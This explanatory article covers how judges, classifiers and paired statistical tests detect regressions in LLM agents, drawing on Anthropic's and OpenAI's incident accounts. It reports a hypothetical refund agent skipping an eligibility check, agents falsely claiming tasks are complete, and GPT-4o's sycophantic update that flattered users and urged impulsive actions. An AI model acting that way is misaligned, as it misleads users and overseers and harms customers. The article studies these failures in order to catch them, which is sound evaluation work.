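# Detecting regressions in LLM agents with output-based judges and classifiers

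## What a regression is and how output-based detectors look for it

In software engineering, a regression is a defect that appears in previously working software after a change. The term is also used for large language model (LLM) agents, which are language models that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools, for example to look up an order or send a payment. An agent can handle the same task well on one attempt and badly on the next, so one failure after an update is weak evidence that the update made the agent worse. For agents, a regression therefore means a rise in the rate of faulty behaviour between a baseline version and a candidate version.

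Developers who cannot read every transcript rely on automatic detectors. One kind is a judge, a second language model prompted to grade the agent's output. Another is a classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples to score outputs, often using only word frequencies. Both can detect a fault, but they also respond to unrelated properties, such as the length of a reply or the confidence of its wording, and an update to an agent often changes those properties too.

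### An agent that stops checking

Take a customer-support agent that handles refunds. Its written procedure has it verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, refund the authorised amount and reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk around a procedure of this kind. One attempt by the agent at one customer's request is a run, and it includes the messages, the tool calls, the tool results and the final reply. (Papers also call this a trajectory or a trace.)

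Now suppose the supplier of the underlying model ships an update, and the agent begins to issue some refunds without checking eligibility. In Mohammadi's environment, as with a real payments interface, the refund tool pays out whether or not the check took place. If the customer happens to be eligible for a full refund, they receive the right amount, and the agent's reply can be identical to one from a correct run. Skipping the check is still a fault, because a fault is anything the agent did wrong in the run, whether or not it is visible in the output. The agent might also skip the check for a customer who isn't eligible.

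Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database has no reservation. The refund agent is a harder case because checking the database would reveal nothing wrong either.

In *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression testing, Bhardwaj (2026) defines an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a language model and the control logic that ties them together. A change to any of these can cause a regression, and the team that runs the agent may not have made the change. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new model version or a revised document collection can alter behaviour with no visible change to the host application's code. In an invented but plausible example from Bhardwaj, an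 agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday, the provider silently updates the model, and by Wednesday the figure has fallen to 71%, a drop the team discovers through customer complaints.

Bhardwaj objects that existing evaluation tools measure how good an agent is but not whether it got worse. In his test, a drop in pass rate counts as a regression only if it reaches a minimum size, so that a trivial drop does not block a release. Anthropic similarly distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which cover tasks the agent already handles and should pass nearly every time.

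### From an output to a score

A judge needs an instruction, a view and a format for its answer. The view is the part of the run that the judge receives, which may be the final reply alone or every step. The refund agent's skipped check appears only in the steps, so a judge that receives only the final reply cannot see it. Mohammadi's judges receive the written procedure and a list of fault types, and must give their reasoning before their verdict. The version that receives only the request and the reply is also told not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure.

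The detector must then convert the verdict into a number. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when the environment shows they have not. The judges returned a true-or-false value for "completed" and a confidence. The suspicion score was one minus the confidence if the verdict was "completed", and the confidence itself otherwise. For example, "completed" with confidence 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and "not completed" with confidence 0.8 gives 0.8. Outputs that score above a chosen threshold are flagged.

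Much of a judge's appeal is that it can be used without any labelled runs, but estimating its error rates does require labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates these rates with a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. Anthropic also lists calibration against human graders as a requirement for this type of grader.

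A classifier needs labels before it can produce any score at all. The simplest of Advani's classifiers counts the words and two-word phrases in a run and gives less weight to those that occur in most runs, a scheme with the name TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Logistic regression then learns one coefficient for each term. With x₁, x₂ and so on for the weighted counts, w₁, w₂ and so on for the coefficients and b for a constant, the score is

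s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Terms with positive coefficients push a run towards "faulty", terms with negative ones pull it back. The text need not be prose. For one of his two benchmarks Advani fed the classifier the sequence of the agent's tool calls and no natural language.

To train a classifier for the refund agent, a team would have to collect past runs with and without a skipped check and label each correctly. The classifier would then give weight to whatever separated the two groups. If most of the faulty runs came from one model that often closed with "all set", the phrase would get a positive coefficient. It would then also raise the score of a later version that used the phrase but never skipped the check.

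### Flagging a single run

Suppose the agent completes 1,000 runs and skips the check in 100 of them. A detector with access to every step flags 70 of the 100 faulty runs and 45 of the 900 fault-free ones.

The detector's recall is the share of faulty runs that it flags, here 70 of 100, or 0.70. Its false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free runs that it flags, 45 of 900, or 0.05. Its flag rate is the share of all runs that it flags, 115 of 1,000, or 0.115. Statisticians also call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity".

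Precision, the share of flags that point to a real fault, also matters to anyone who reviews the flagged runs. Here it is 70 of 115, about 61%. Precision depends on how common faults are, so a figure from a test set with many faults does not apply to live traffic. One of Mohammadi's judges raised no false alarms in 100 fault-free runs, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of traffic were faulty, the judge's precision would be 1.00 at the observed rates but only 0.55 at that upper limit.

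A detector that flags every run has a recall of 1, so Mohammadi also reports paired discrimination, which is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the correct runs he made them from.

All of these figures change when the threshold moves, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a detector scores a random faulty run above a random fault-free one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If two faulty runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two fault-free runs score 0.6 and 0.2, the faulty run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

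A high AUROC makes a detector useful for picking out runs for human review, but doesn't make it reliable for comparing two versions. If the new version's writing style adds 0.2 to the score of every run, faulty or not, the ranking of runs within each version doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC. But at a fixed threshold, the detector flags more of the new version's runs.

### Comparing two versions

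Write p for the fault rate, r for the recall and f for the false-alarm rate. A flagged run is either a faulty run that the detector caught or a fault-free run that set off a false alarm. The first kind makes up a share r·p of all runs and the second a share f·(1 − p), so the flag rate q is

q = r·p + f·(1 − p).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship and credits the estimator that follows from it to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues derive the same equation for LLM judges. (They count correct answers where the version above counts faults, but the form is identical.)

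For the refund agent, p = 0.10, r = 0.70 and f = 0.05, so the flag rate is 0.07 + 0.045 = 0.115, slightly above the true fault rate of 0.10. Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high when the thing being measured is rare and too low when it is common. For this detector, the change from too high to too low happens at a fault rate of about 0.14.

The bias in each flag rate would do little harm to a comparison if r and f stayed constant. The identity can be rewritten as q = f + (r − f)·p, so a change in the fault rate would then change the flag rate by r − f times as much. If the refund agent's fault rate doubles to 0.20, the flag rate rises from 0.115 to 0.18. The detector understates the rise but gets its direction right. Even a poor detector with constant r and f would get the direction right if r exceeded f, but with a small gap between them it would need many more runs to distinguish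 the change from noise.

A change in q therefore shows a change in p only if r and f stayed the same, and an update to an agent can easily change either one. The table gives the baseline, a case in which the comparison works and two in which it fails.

| Version | Fault rate p | Recall r | False-alarm rate f | Flag rate q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.115 |
| More faults, same detector behaviour | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.180 |
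| Same faults, new writing style | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.205 |
| More faults, more confident wording | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.115 |

In the third row, the new version skips the check exactly as often as the old one. Only its writing style has changed, perhaps to curter replies, and the judge marks that style down, which raises the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.15. The flag rate nearly doubles, to a higher level than if the fault rate had really doubled. A team that blocked releases based on the flag rate would block this one even though the fault is no more common than before.

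In the fourth row, the fault rate has doubled, but the new version also reports its work more confidently, and the judge now catches only 37.5% of the faulty runs. Per 1,000 runs, it flags 75 of the 200 faulty ones and 40 of the 800 others. The total is 115, the same as before, so the dashboard shows no change despite the regression. This scenario is realistic, since Advani found that judges rated runs with assertive completion language as more complete whether or not the agent had finished the task.

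Some algebra shows where the danger mostly lies. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and the new version,

q₁ − q₀ = (r₁ − f₁)(p₁ − p₀) + p₀(r₁ − r₀) + (1 − p₀)(f₁ − f₀).

Only the first term involves a change in the fault rate. The other two come from the detector. At a baseline fault rate of 0.10, a shift in the false-alarm rate has nine times the effect of an equal shift in recall, because nine runs in ten are fault-free. The rarer the fault, the more the comparison depends on how the detector treats fault-free runs. Adding runs shrinks the random error in q but not the two detector terms, so a large sample makes the false alarm in the third row look more certain.

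*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a clear case of a judge ranking two real models in the wrong order, though on multiple-choice questions rather than agent runs. On the biology questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B answered 23.4% wrongly and Qwen 2.5 7B 28.2%. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and rejected 30.1% of Gemma's responses but only 17.4% of Qwen's. The better model therefore looked much worse, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

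Fiedler's calibration data show why. The judge's recall for wrong answers was similar for the two models, about 35% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen, but its false-alarm rate was 25% for Gemma and 1% for Qwen. This is a real example of the case in the table's third row. If Qwen had been the version in service and Gemma the candidate, the judge would have reported an improvement as a regression. A second judge produced the same reversal. On mathematics questions, the two models were only 0.3 percentage points apart, but the Mistral judge still placed Gemma 4.6 points behind. Two unrelated models probably differ in style more than two versions of one agent do, so reversals of this size may be less common in regression testing. But replacing one model with another is an ordinary update for an agent, and the two models may then differ in style as much as Gemma and Qwen do.

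A flag rate of zero is no more trustworthy than a high one. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic release gate flagged none of 100 runs in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge was only partly responsible for the misses. In a set of 220 runs, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not receive the judge's scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks. The gate's recall r on the defects that reviewers found was effectively zero, as was its false-alarm rate f. The identity then gives q = 0 for every fault rate p, so the gate would still have flagged nothing if the fault rate had doubled.

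Fiedler recommends estimating a judge's error rates separately for each model being compared. A team can correct a flag rate for detector errors, but the correction is only as accurate as the values of r and f used in it. In his biology case, the raw comparison wrongly put Gemma about 13 points behind, and a correction that used labels from Qwen alone widened the gap to 33 points. A team's existing labels usually come from the old version, so the team cannot use them to detect a change in f in the new one.

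## Regressions that reached users: accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of changes that passed their internal checks and then made a product worse for its users. Anthropic's accounts concern its Claude models and Claude Code, the coding agent built on them. OpenAI's main account concerns GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a chat model rather than an agent, so it is relevant to behavioural regressions in general but not to tool use. Neither company says in these accounts whether language models graded its evaluations. The incidents are therefore evidence of how test scores can fail to reveal a regression, but only indirect evidence about judges.

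### Bugs in Anthropic's serving software, 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time, all in the software that serves the models to users.

| Bug | Models | Dates (2025) | Reach that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
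| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for Opus, 25 August–2 September for Sonnet | No figure |
| Faulty choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both); rolled back on 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 | No figure |

The misrouted requests went to servers configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent many more short requests there. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This share is much larger than 0.8% or even 16% partly because a coding session involves many requests, any of which can be misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", so after one request reached a wrong server, the user's next request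 would probably go to the same server. Some users therefore had a bad experience throughout, while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic usually relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small "canary" group. The evaluations did not detect the degradation users reported. Anthropic attributes this to noisy evaluations and to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. It published no scores, so readers can only infer the size of the effect.

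The misrouting could have gone undetected at first simply because it was rare. On a benchmark of 1,000 one-request tasks where the model normally succeeds 90% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by less than 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request failed. That is within the 95% margin for sampling noise, about 1.9 points either way. When 16% of requests were misrouted, the drop could have been much larger, so noise is a weaker explanation. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors. This suggests that its earlier evaluations mostly didn't pass through the faulty routing, in which case a larger benchmark would not have helped.

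Recovery from errors matters most for agents. If a corrupted token causes a syntax error in a program, a coding agent may run the program, read the error message and fix the line. The finished program then passes its test, but the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens. As with the refund agent's skipped check, the fault is in the agent's steps.

The token bug was hard to reproduce even for engineers who were looking for it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and draws one at random from the more likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic's software did parts of this calculation at different numerical precisions, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had found a form of the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround, which it removed in August 2025 when it rewrote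 the code to eliminate the cause. Removing the workaround exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the bug's appearance also depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. A test run under other conditions might never trigger the bug, however many tasks it included.

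Of the three bugs, the corrupted output was the easiest to detect from text. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a check needs neither a judge nor training data. Opus 4.1 users may also have had trouble with tool calls in Claude Code, according to a notice from the time quoted by the developer Simon Willison. The notice covers 56.5 hours from 25 to 28 August, which matches the corruption bug's dates for that model.

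Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary variation in feedback. By late August, the reports were frequent enough to prompt an investigation. Even then, Anthropic did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. Its privacy controls also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. In *Model output quality* (2025), its running notice on the incident, Anthropic credits detailed community reports with helping it isolate the bugs. Besides the production tests, the company developed evaluations that separate working from broken implementations more reliably, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

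### Claude Code in early 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) followed seven months later, on 23 April. This time the faults came from three changes to the agent's settings, control logic and prompt. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Anthropic does not say how many users each change affected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort scored slightly lower, with much less delay on most tasks. Users complained that the agent felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the decline, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered. The slight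 average loss may also hide a serious one on the hardest tasks, though Anthropic does not report results by difficulty.

The second change, made on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. To make it cheaper to resume old sessions, Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

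This bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, and automated tests are unlikely to pause that long in the middle of a task. An unrelated change to the display of reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. The bug could also be found without grading outputs. Anthropic believes that it made users' allowances run out faster, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the stored copies that make repeated requests cheaper. Monitoring token costs might have revealed this. Anthropic also later had its newer model, Opus 4.7, review the faulty code with access to the related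 repositories, and it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was a system prompt instruction that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100, unless the task required more. After weeks of internal testing showed no regression, Anthropic shipped the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It then ran a broader set of evaluations on versions of the prompt with individual lines removed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

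The first set of tests evidently had no tasks that the word limits harmed, or too few to show the harm. The 3% drop could also be due to chance, since Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how large they were, and one of many evaluations will often show a drop by chance. That is less likely because the drop appeared in two models. Removing single lines from the prompt also gave a cleaner comparison than users had, since anyone who moved to Opus 4.7 on release day got a new model and a new prompt at once. An instruction like this is meant to shorten replies, so a judge whose scores depend on length would score the replies differently even if the work had not got worse.

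Users again noticed the problems first. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March, but initially neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

One outside user, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, tried to measure the decline. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she drew on more than 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls, and dated it to about February. An automatic check for attempts to stop work early, dodge responsibility or ask for needless permission had flagged nothing in early March but later flagged about ten cases a day.

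Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, answered that a new setting hid the model's reasoning from locally stored transcripts without reducing it. Claude, which read such transcripts for the analysis, might have taken the missing text as a sign that the model was reasoning less. The setting's name includes the date 12 February 2026, close to the start of the alleged decline. If Cherny is right, part of the measured drop came from a change in what the transcripts showed. The setting explains the flagged behaviour less well, because that began to increase only in March, when Anthropic's first real change took effect. But the flagged behaviour was counted per day, so the count would also rise if people used the agent more, and TechRadar doesn't give the number of sessions per day. The analysis may well have reached the correct conclusion that something had got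 worse, partly from faulty evidence.

Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote on Hacker News that an earlier fault in the agent's control software had appeared on 26 January 2026 and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January. In the same thread, a co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench criticised an outside test that seemed to run 50 tasks once a day. The co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, and noted that even overloaded servers could change the score. Another commenter replied that a test for degradation should count the effects of overload. If the true pass rate is 50%, a single run of 50 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so a two-day fault would have to be severe to stand out.

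Fortune (2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models and that it lowered the effort setting because of long delays. Grading outputs can't show which motive was the real one. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, with separate results for each model, and to roll out more slowly any change that might make a model less intelligent. It also says more of its staff will use the exact version that customers have.

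### GPT-4o and the approval of users

OpenAI's incident was shorter than Anthropic's and affected one model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the timeline. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company doesn't say how many people the update affected, though its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's total use at 500 million people a week. OpenAI caught the problem within days, where Anthropic took weeks, perhaps because OpenAI's update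 reached all of the model's traffic at once and changed behaviour in a consistent direction.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

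Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the evaluation and A/B test results and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

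The offline evaluations missed the regression because they did not cover the behaviour. The A/B test missed it because its metrics included the same kind of ratings that had helped to produce the fault. The flag-rate identity shows how this can happen, with a thumbs-down as the flag and a sycophantic reply as the fault. If users give a thumbs-down to 2% of sycophantic replies and 5% of other replies, recall r is lower than the false-alarm rate f, so the flag rate falls as faults become more common. When sycophantic replies rise from 10% to 30%, the thumbs-down rate falls from 4.7% to 4.1%, and the worse version looks better. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published none, but it did describe the same mechanism when it said that feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its earlier post, OpenAI also said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how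 people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a version before launch.

### A word that a reward signal favoured

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a milder change, which also reached the company's coding agent, Codex. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Since the release, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. No failing evaluation had pointed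 to the habit, and although OpenAI could easily measure it by counting words, it did so only after the researcher suggested which words to count.

OpenAI traced the cause after the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Replies in "Nerdy", an optional playful personality, made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per reply elsewhere. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Training also spread the words to replies outside the Nerdy personality.

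In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed it mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to the agent's prompt to suppress these mentions.

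## Comparing two versions of the same agent

Anthropic partly blamed noisy evaluations for its failure to catch bugs in 2025. It later found a 3% drop in Claude Code, which is hard to interpret because it published no sample sizes. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether the gap between two scores is larger than chance would produce. The answer depends heavily on whether both versions attempted the same tasks, because some of the noise cancels out if they did.

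### Counting the tasks that flipped

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) tests whether changes that make a language model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. It mostly studies quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. The method works for any two versions of an agent, as long as each task ends in a pass or a fail.

The tester runs both versions on the same N tasks and sorts the tasks into four groups. Let a be the number that both versions fail, b the number that only the old version passes, c the number that only the new version passes, and d the number that both pass. The old pass rate is (b + d)/N and the new one is (c + d)/N, so the drop is

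(b + d)/N − (c + d)/N = (b − c)/N.

Tasks on which the two versions agree cancel out, so all the evidence about which version is better comes from the b + c tasks whose outcomes changed, of which b got worse and c got better.

If the two versions have the same true pass rate, a task is as likely to flip one way as the other. The number of flips for the worse then follows a Binomial(b + c, 1/2) distribution, like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b flips for the worse. If it is small, two equally good versions would rarely produce such a lopsided split.

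The statistician Quinn McNemar published an approximate form of this test in 1947. Kübler and colleagues calculate the binomial probability exactly and look only for declines, which halves the p-value when the new version scores lower. They call this version the exact one-sided McNemar test.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, 60 pass only with the old version (b = 60) and 40 pass only with the new one (c = 40), so the pass rate drops by 2 percentage points. If each of these 100 tasks were equally likely to favor either version, the chance of 60 or more favoring the old one would be about 0.03. At the usual 5% level, the tester would conclude that the new version is worse. A tester who had only the two pass rates, say 51% and 49%, would have to treat them as independent samples. The standard error of the difference would then be √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 2.2 points, and the p-value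 would be about 0.19, too high to conclude that the new version is worse.

The paired standard error is smaller because, when the versions are equally good, the variance of the difference is the share of tasks whose result flips between versions, divided by the number of tasks. If 10% of 1,000 tasks flip, the standard error is √(0.1 / 1,000), or 1 percentage point. The unpaired variance is five times as large, so a tester who ignored the pairing would need about 5,000 tasks to get the same precision.

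Pairing helps less when an agent is erratic. Kübler and colleagues give 10% as a typical flip rate for models altered to run more efficiently, on benchmarks that mostly involve little or no random sampling. The rate is probably higher for an agent that makes many random choices in a run. If 400 of the 1,000 tasks flipped, the same 2-point drop would mean b = 210 and c = 190, and the p-value would rise to 0.17. If both versions had an independent 50% chance of passing each task, about half the tasks would flip and pairing would not help at all.

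Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks that never flip, because they lengthen the evaluation without adding evidence. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, sampling its answers with some randomness. The result never changed on 5,604 questions. Dropping these nearly halved the benchmark but kept 89% of the questions that flipped in one altered model and 86% in another.

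This trimming is riskier for agents. The tester would remove a task that the refund agent passes ten times out of ten, but an update that drops the eligibility check could make the agent fail that task every time. Testers can't use random variation in the old version's results to predict which tasks a new kind of fault will affect. The first tests removed would include the regression tests that Anthropic recommends, which an agent should pass nearly every time.

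### How small a drop the test can detect

The Amazon team applied the test to several Llama and Mistral models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They dropped one benchmark for the 70B model, which left 20,282 questions. The table shows five of their 17 comparisons.

| Model and change | Got worse (b) | Got better (c) | Drop, in points | p-value, all questions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
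| Llama 3.1 8B, same command run again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit version (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

Even an identical rerun flipped 331 answers, nearly all of them in mathematics. Computers round intermediate results, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can vary with the hardware or with which other requests share a batch. A small rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Changing the hardware or the serving software flipped up to 2.8% of answers. The test flagged none of these changes, which in theory shouldn't affect quality.

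The 0.79-point drop is strong evidence of a real decline, although the model's score stayed the same on two benchmarks and rose slightly on a third. A rule from earlier work, which treats drops of up to 2 points as negligible, would have missed it.

The 0.3-point result is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Kübler and colleagues test for a decline by pooling all the questions, by considering only the benchmark with the most significant drop, and by merging the benchmarks' separate p-values with Fisher's method. They count a decline as significant if any of the three resulting p-values is below 0.05. For the 70B model these were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Using three tests can raise the false-alarm probability to as much as 15%, though the paper's simulations suggest that it is usually lower. A strict correction for three tests would require the smallest p-value to be below about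 0.017, so the 70B result would not be significant. The same rule also flags an 8-bit version of the 8B model that lost only 0.11 points overall, largely because of 21 flipped questions on one benchmark, 17 of them for the worse.

It still makes sense to combine the results in several ways when an agent handles different kinds of task. In the simulations, pooling was best at detecting a decline spread over all tasks, while the largest single drop worked better when only one kind of task had got worse. For example, if a support agent got worse only at refunds, thousands of unaffected address changes could mask the decline in the pooled result.

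A 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same model with other serving software, which suggests a bug in the first program. They recommend using the test for changes to serving software too. All three of Anthropic's 2025 bugs came from serving software.

### Judges and repeated runs

On these benchmarks, fixed rules decided whether an answer was correct. If a judge decides instead, the test detects a change in the judge's verdicts, which may not reflect a change in the agent's quality. The judge described earlier, which marked down a curter style, flagged 115 runs in 1,000 from the old version and 205 from the new one, although faults were no more common. If 250 verdicts differed between the versions, 170 would have changed from pass to fail and 80 from fail to pass, giving a p-value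 below one in a million. Pairing removes the noise caused by differences in task difficulty, but it does not remove the judge's bias against the curter style.

An inconsistent judge causes a milder problem. Suppose its random errors added 50 flips in each direction to the example with b = 60 and c = 40. The drop would still be 2 points, but with b = 110 and c = 90 the p-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.09. Averaging several verdicts on each run reduces this noise, but it can't remove a preference that the judge shows every time. Bhardwaj recommends averaging where a rule-based check isn't possible. He also gives the measured pass rate as the probability that the agent is correct multiplied by the probability that the judge is correct. This product leaves out the faulty runs that the judge passes, which the flag-rate identity includes.

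Many judges return a score from 1 to 10 instead of a verdict. Converting these scores into passes and fails loses information, because a fall from 9 to 1 can count the same as a fall from 6 to 5. Kübler and colleagues instead apply a permutation test to the difference between the two versions' scores on each task. If the versions are equally good, swapping their scores on any task should make no systematic difference. The tester therefore randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each difference, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. If k of the m repetitions give an average drop at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). On a set of questions scored by an automatic measure of text overlap, this test gave a p-value of 0.0014 for an 8-bit model, compared with 0.047 when the researchers first converted the scores to passes and fails.

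The same test handles several runs per task if the tester first averages the runs on each task and then compares the averages. Counting ten runs on each of 1,000 tasks as 10,000 separate tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If every repetition gave the same result as the first, the counts b = 60 and c = 40 would become 600 and 400, and the p-value would fall from 0.03 to less than one in a billion without any new information. Kübler and colleagues averaged 24 runs per question when they tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. When they cut the amount of text the model could handle from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 58.6%, and the p-value was 0.00001, the smallest that their 100,000 permutations could give.

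Running each task more times reduces the randomness in its average result, but it doesn't add new kinds of request to the suite. If an update harms a kind of request that none of the suite's 30 tasks contains, 1,000 runs of each task won't reveal it.

### Fingerprints of an agent's behaviour

Repeated runs of an agent can be expensive. A tester needs about 215 unpaired runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, according to Bhardwaj's formula. He estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. His framework, AgentAssay, can therefore return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail", so that a team does not treat too small a test as proof that nothing is wrong.

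A pass-or-fail result also discards most of what happened in a run. Bhardwaj instead calculates a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers, from the run's steps. The numbers describe how often the agent used each tool and type of action, how many steps it took, how deeply it nested its tool calls, how long and complex its final output was, whether it met errors and recovered from them, and what the run cost. If the refund agent's eligibility check is a tool call, skipping it would change several of these numbers even when the customer gets the right refund.

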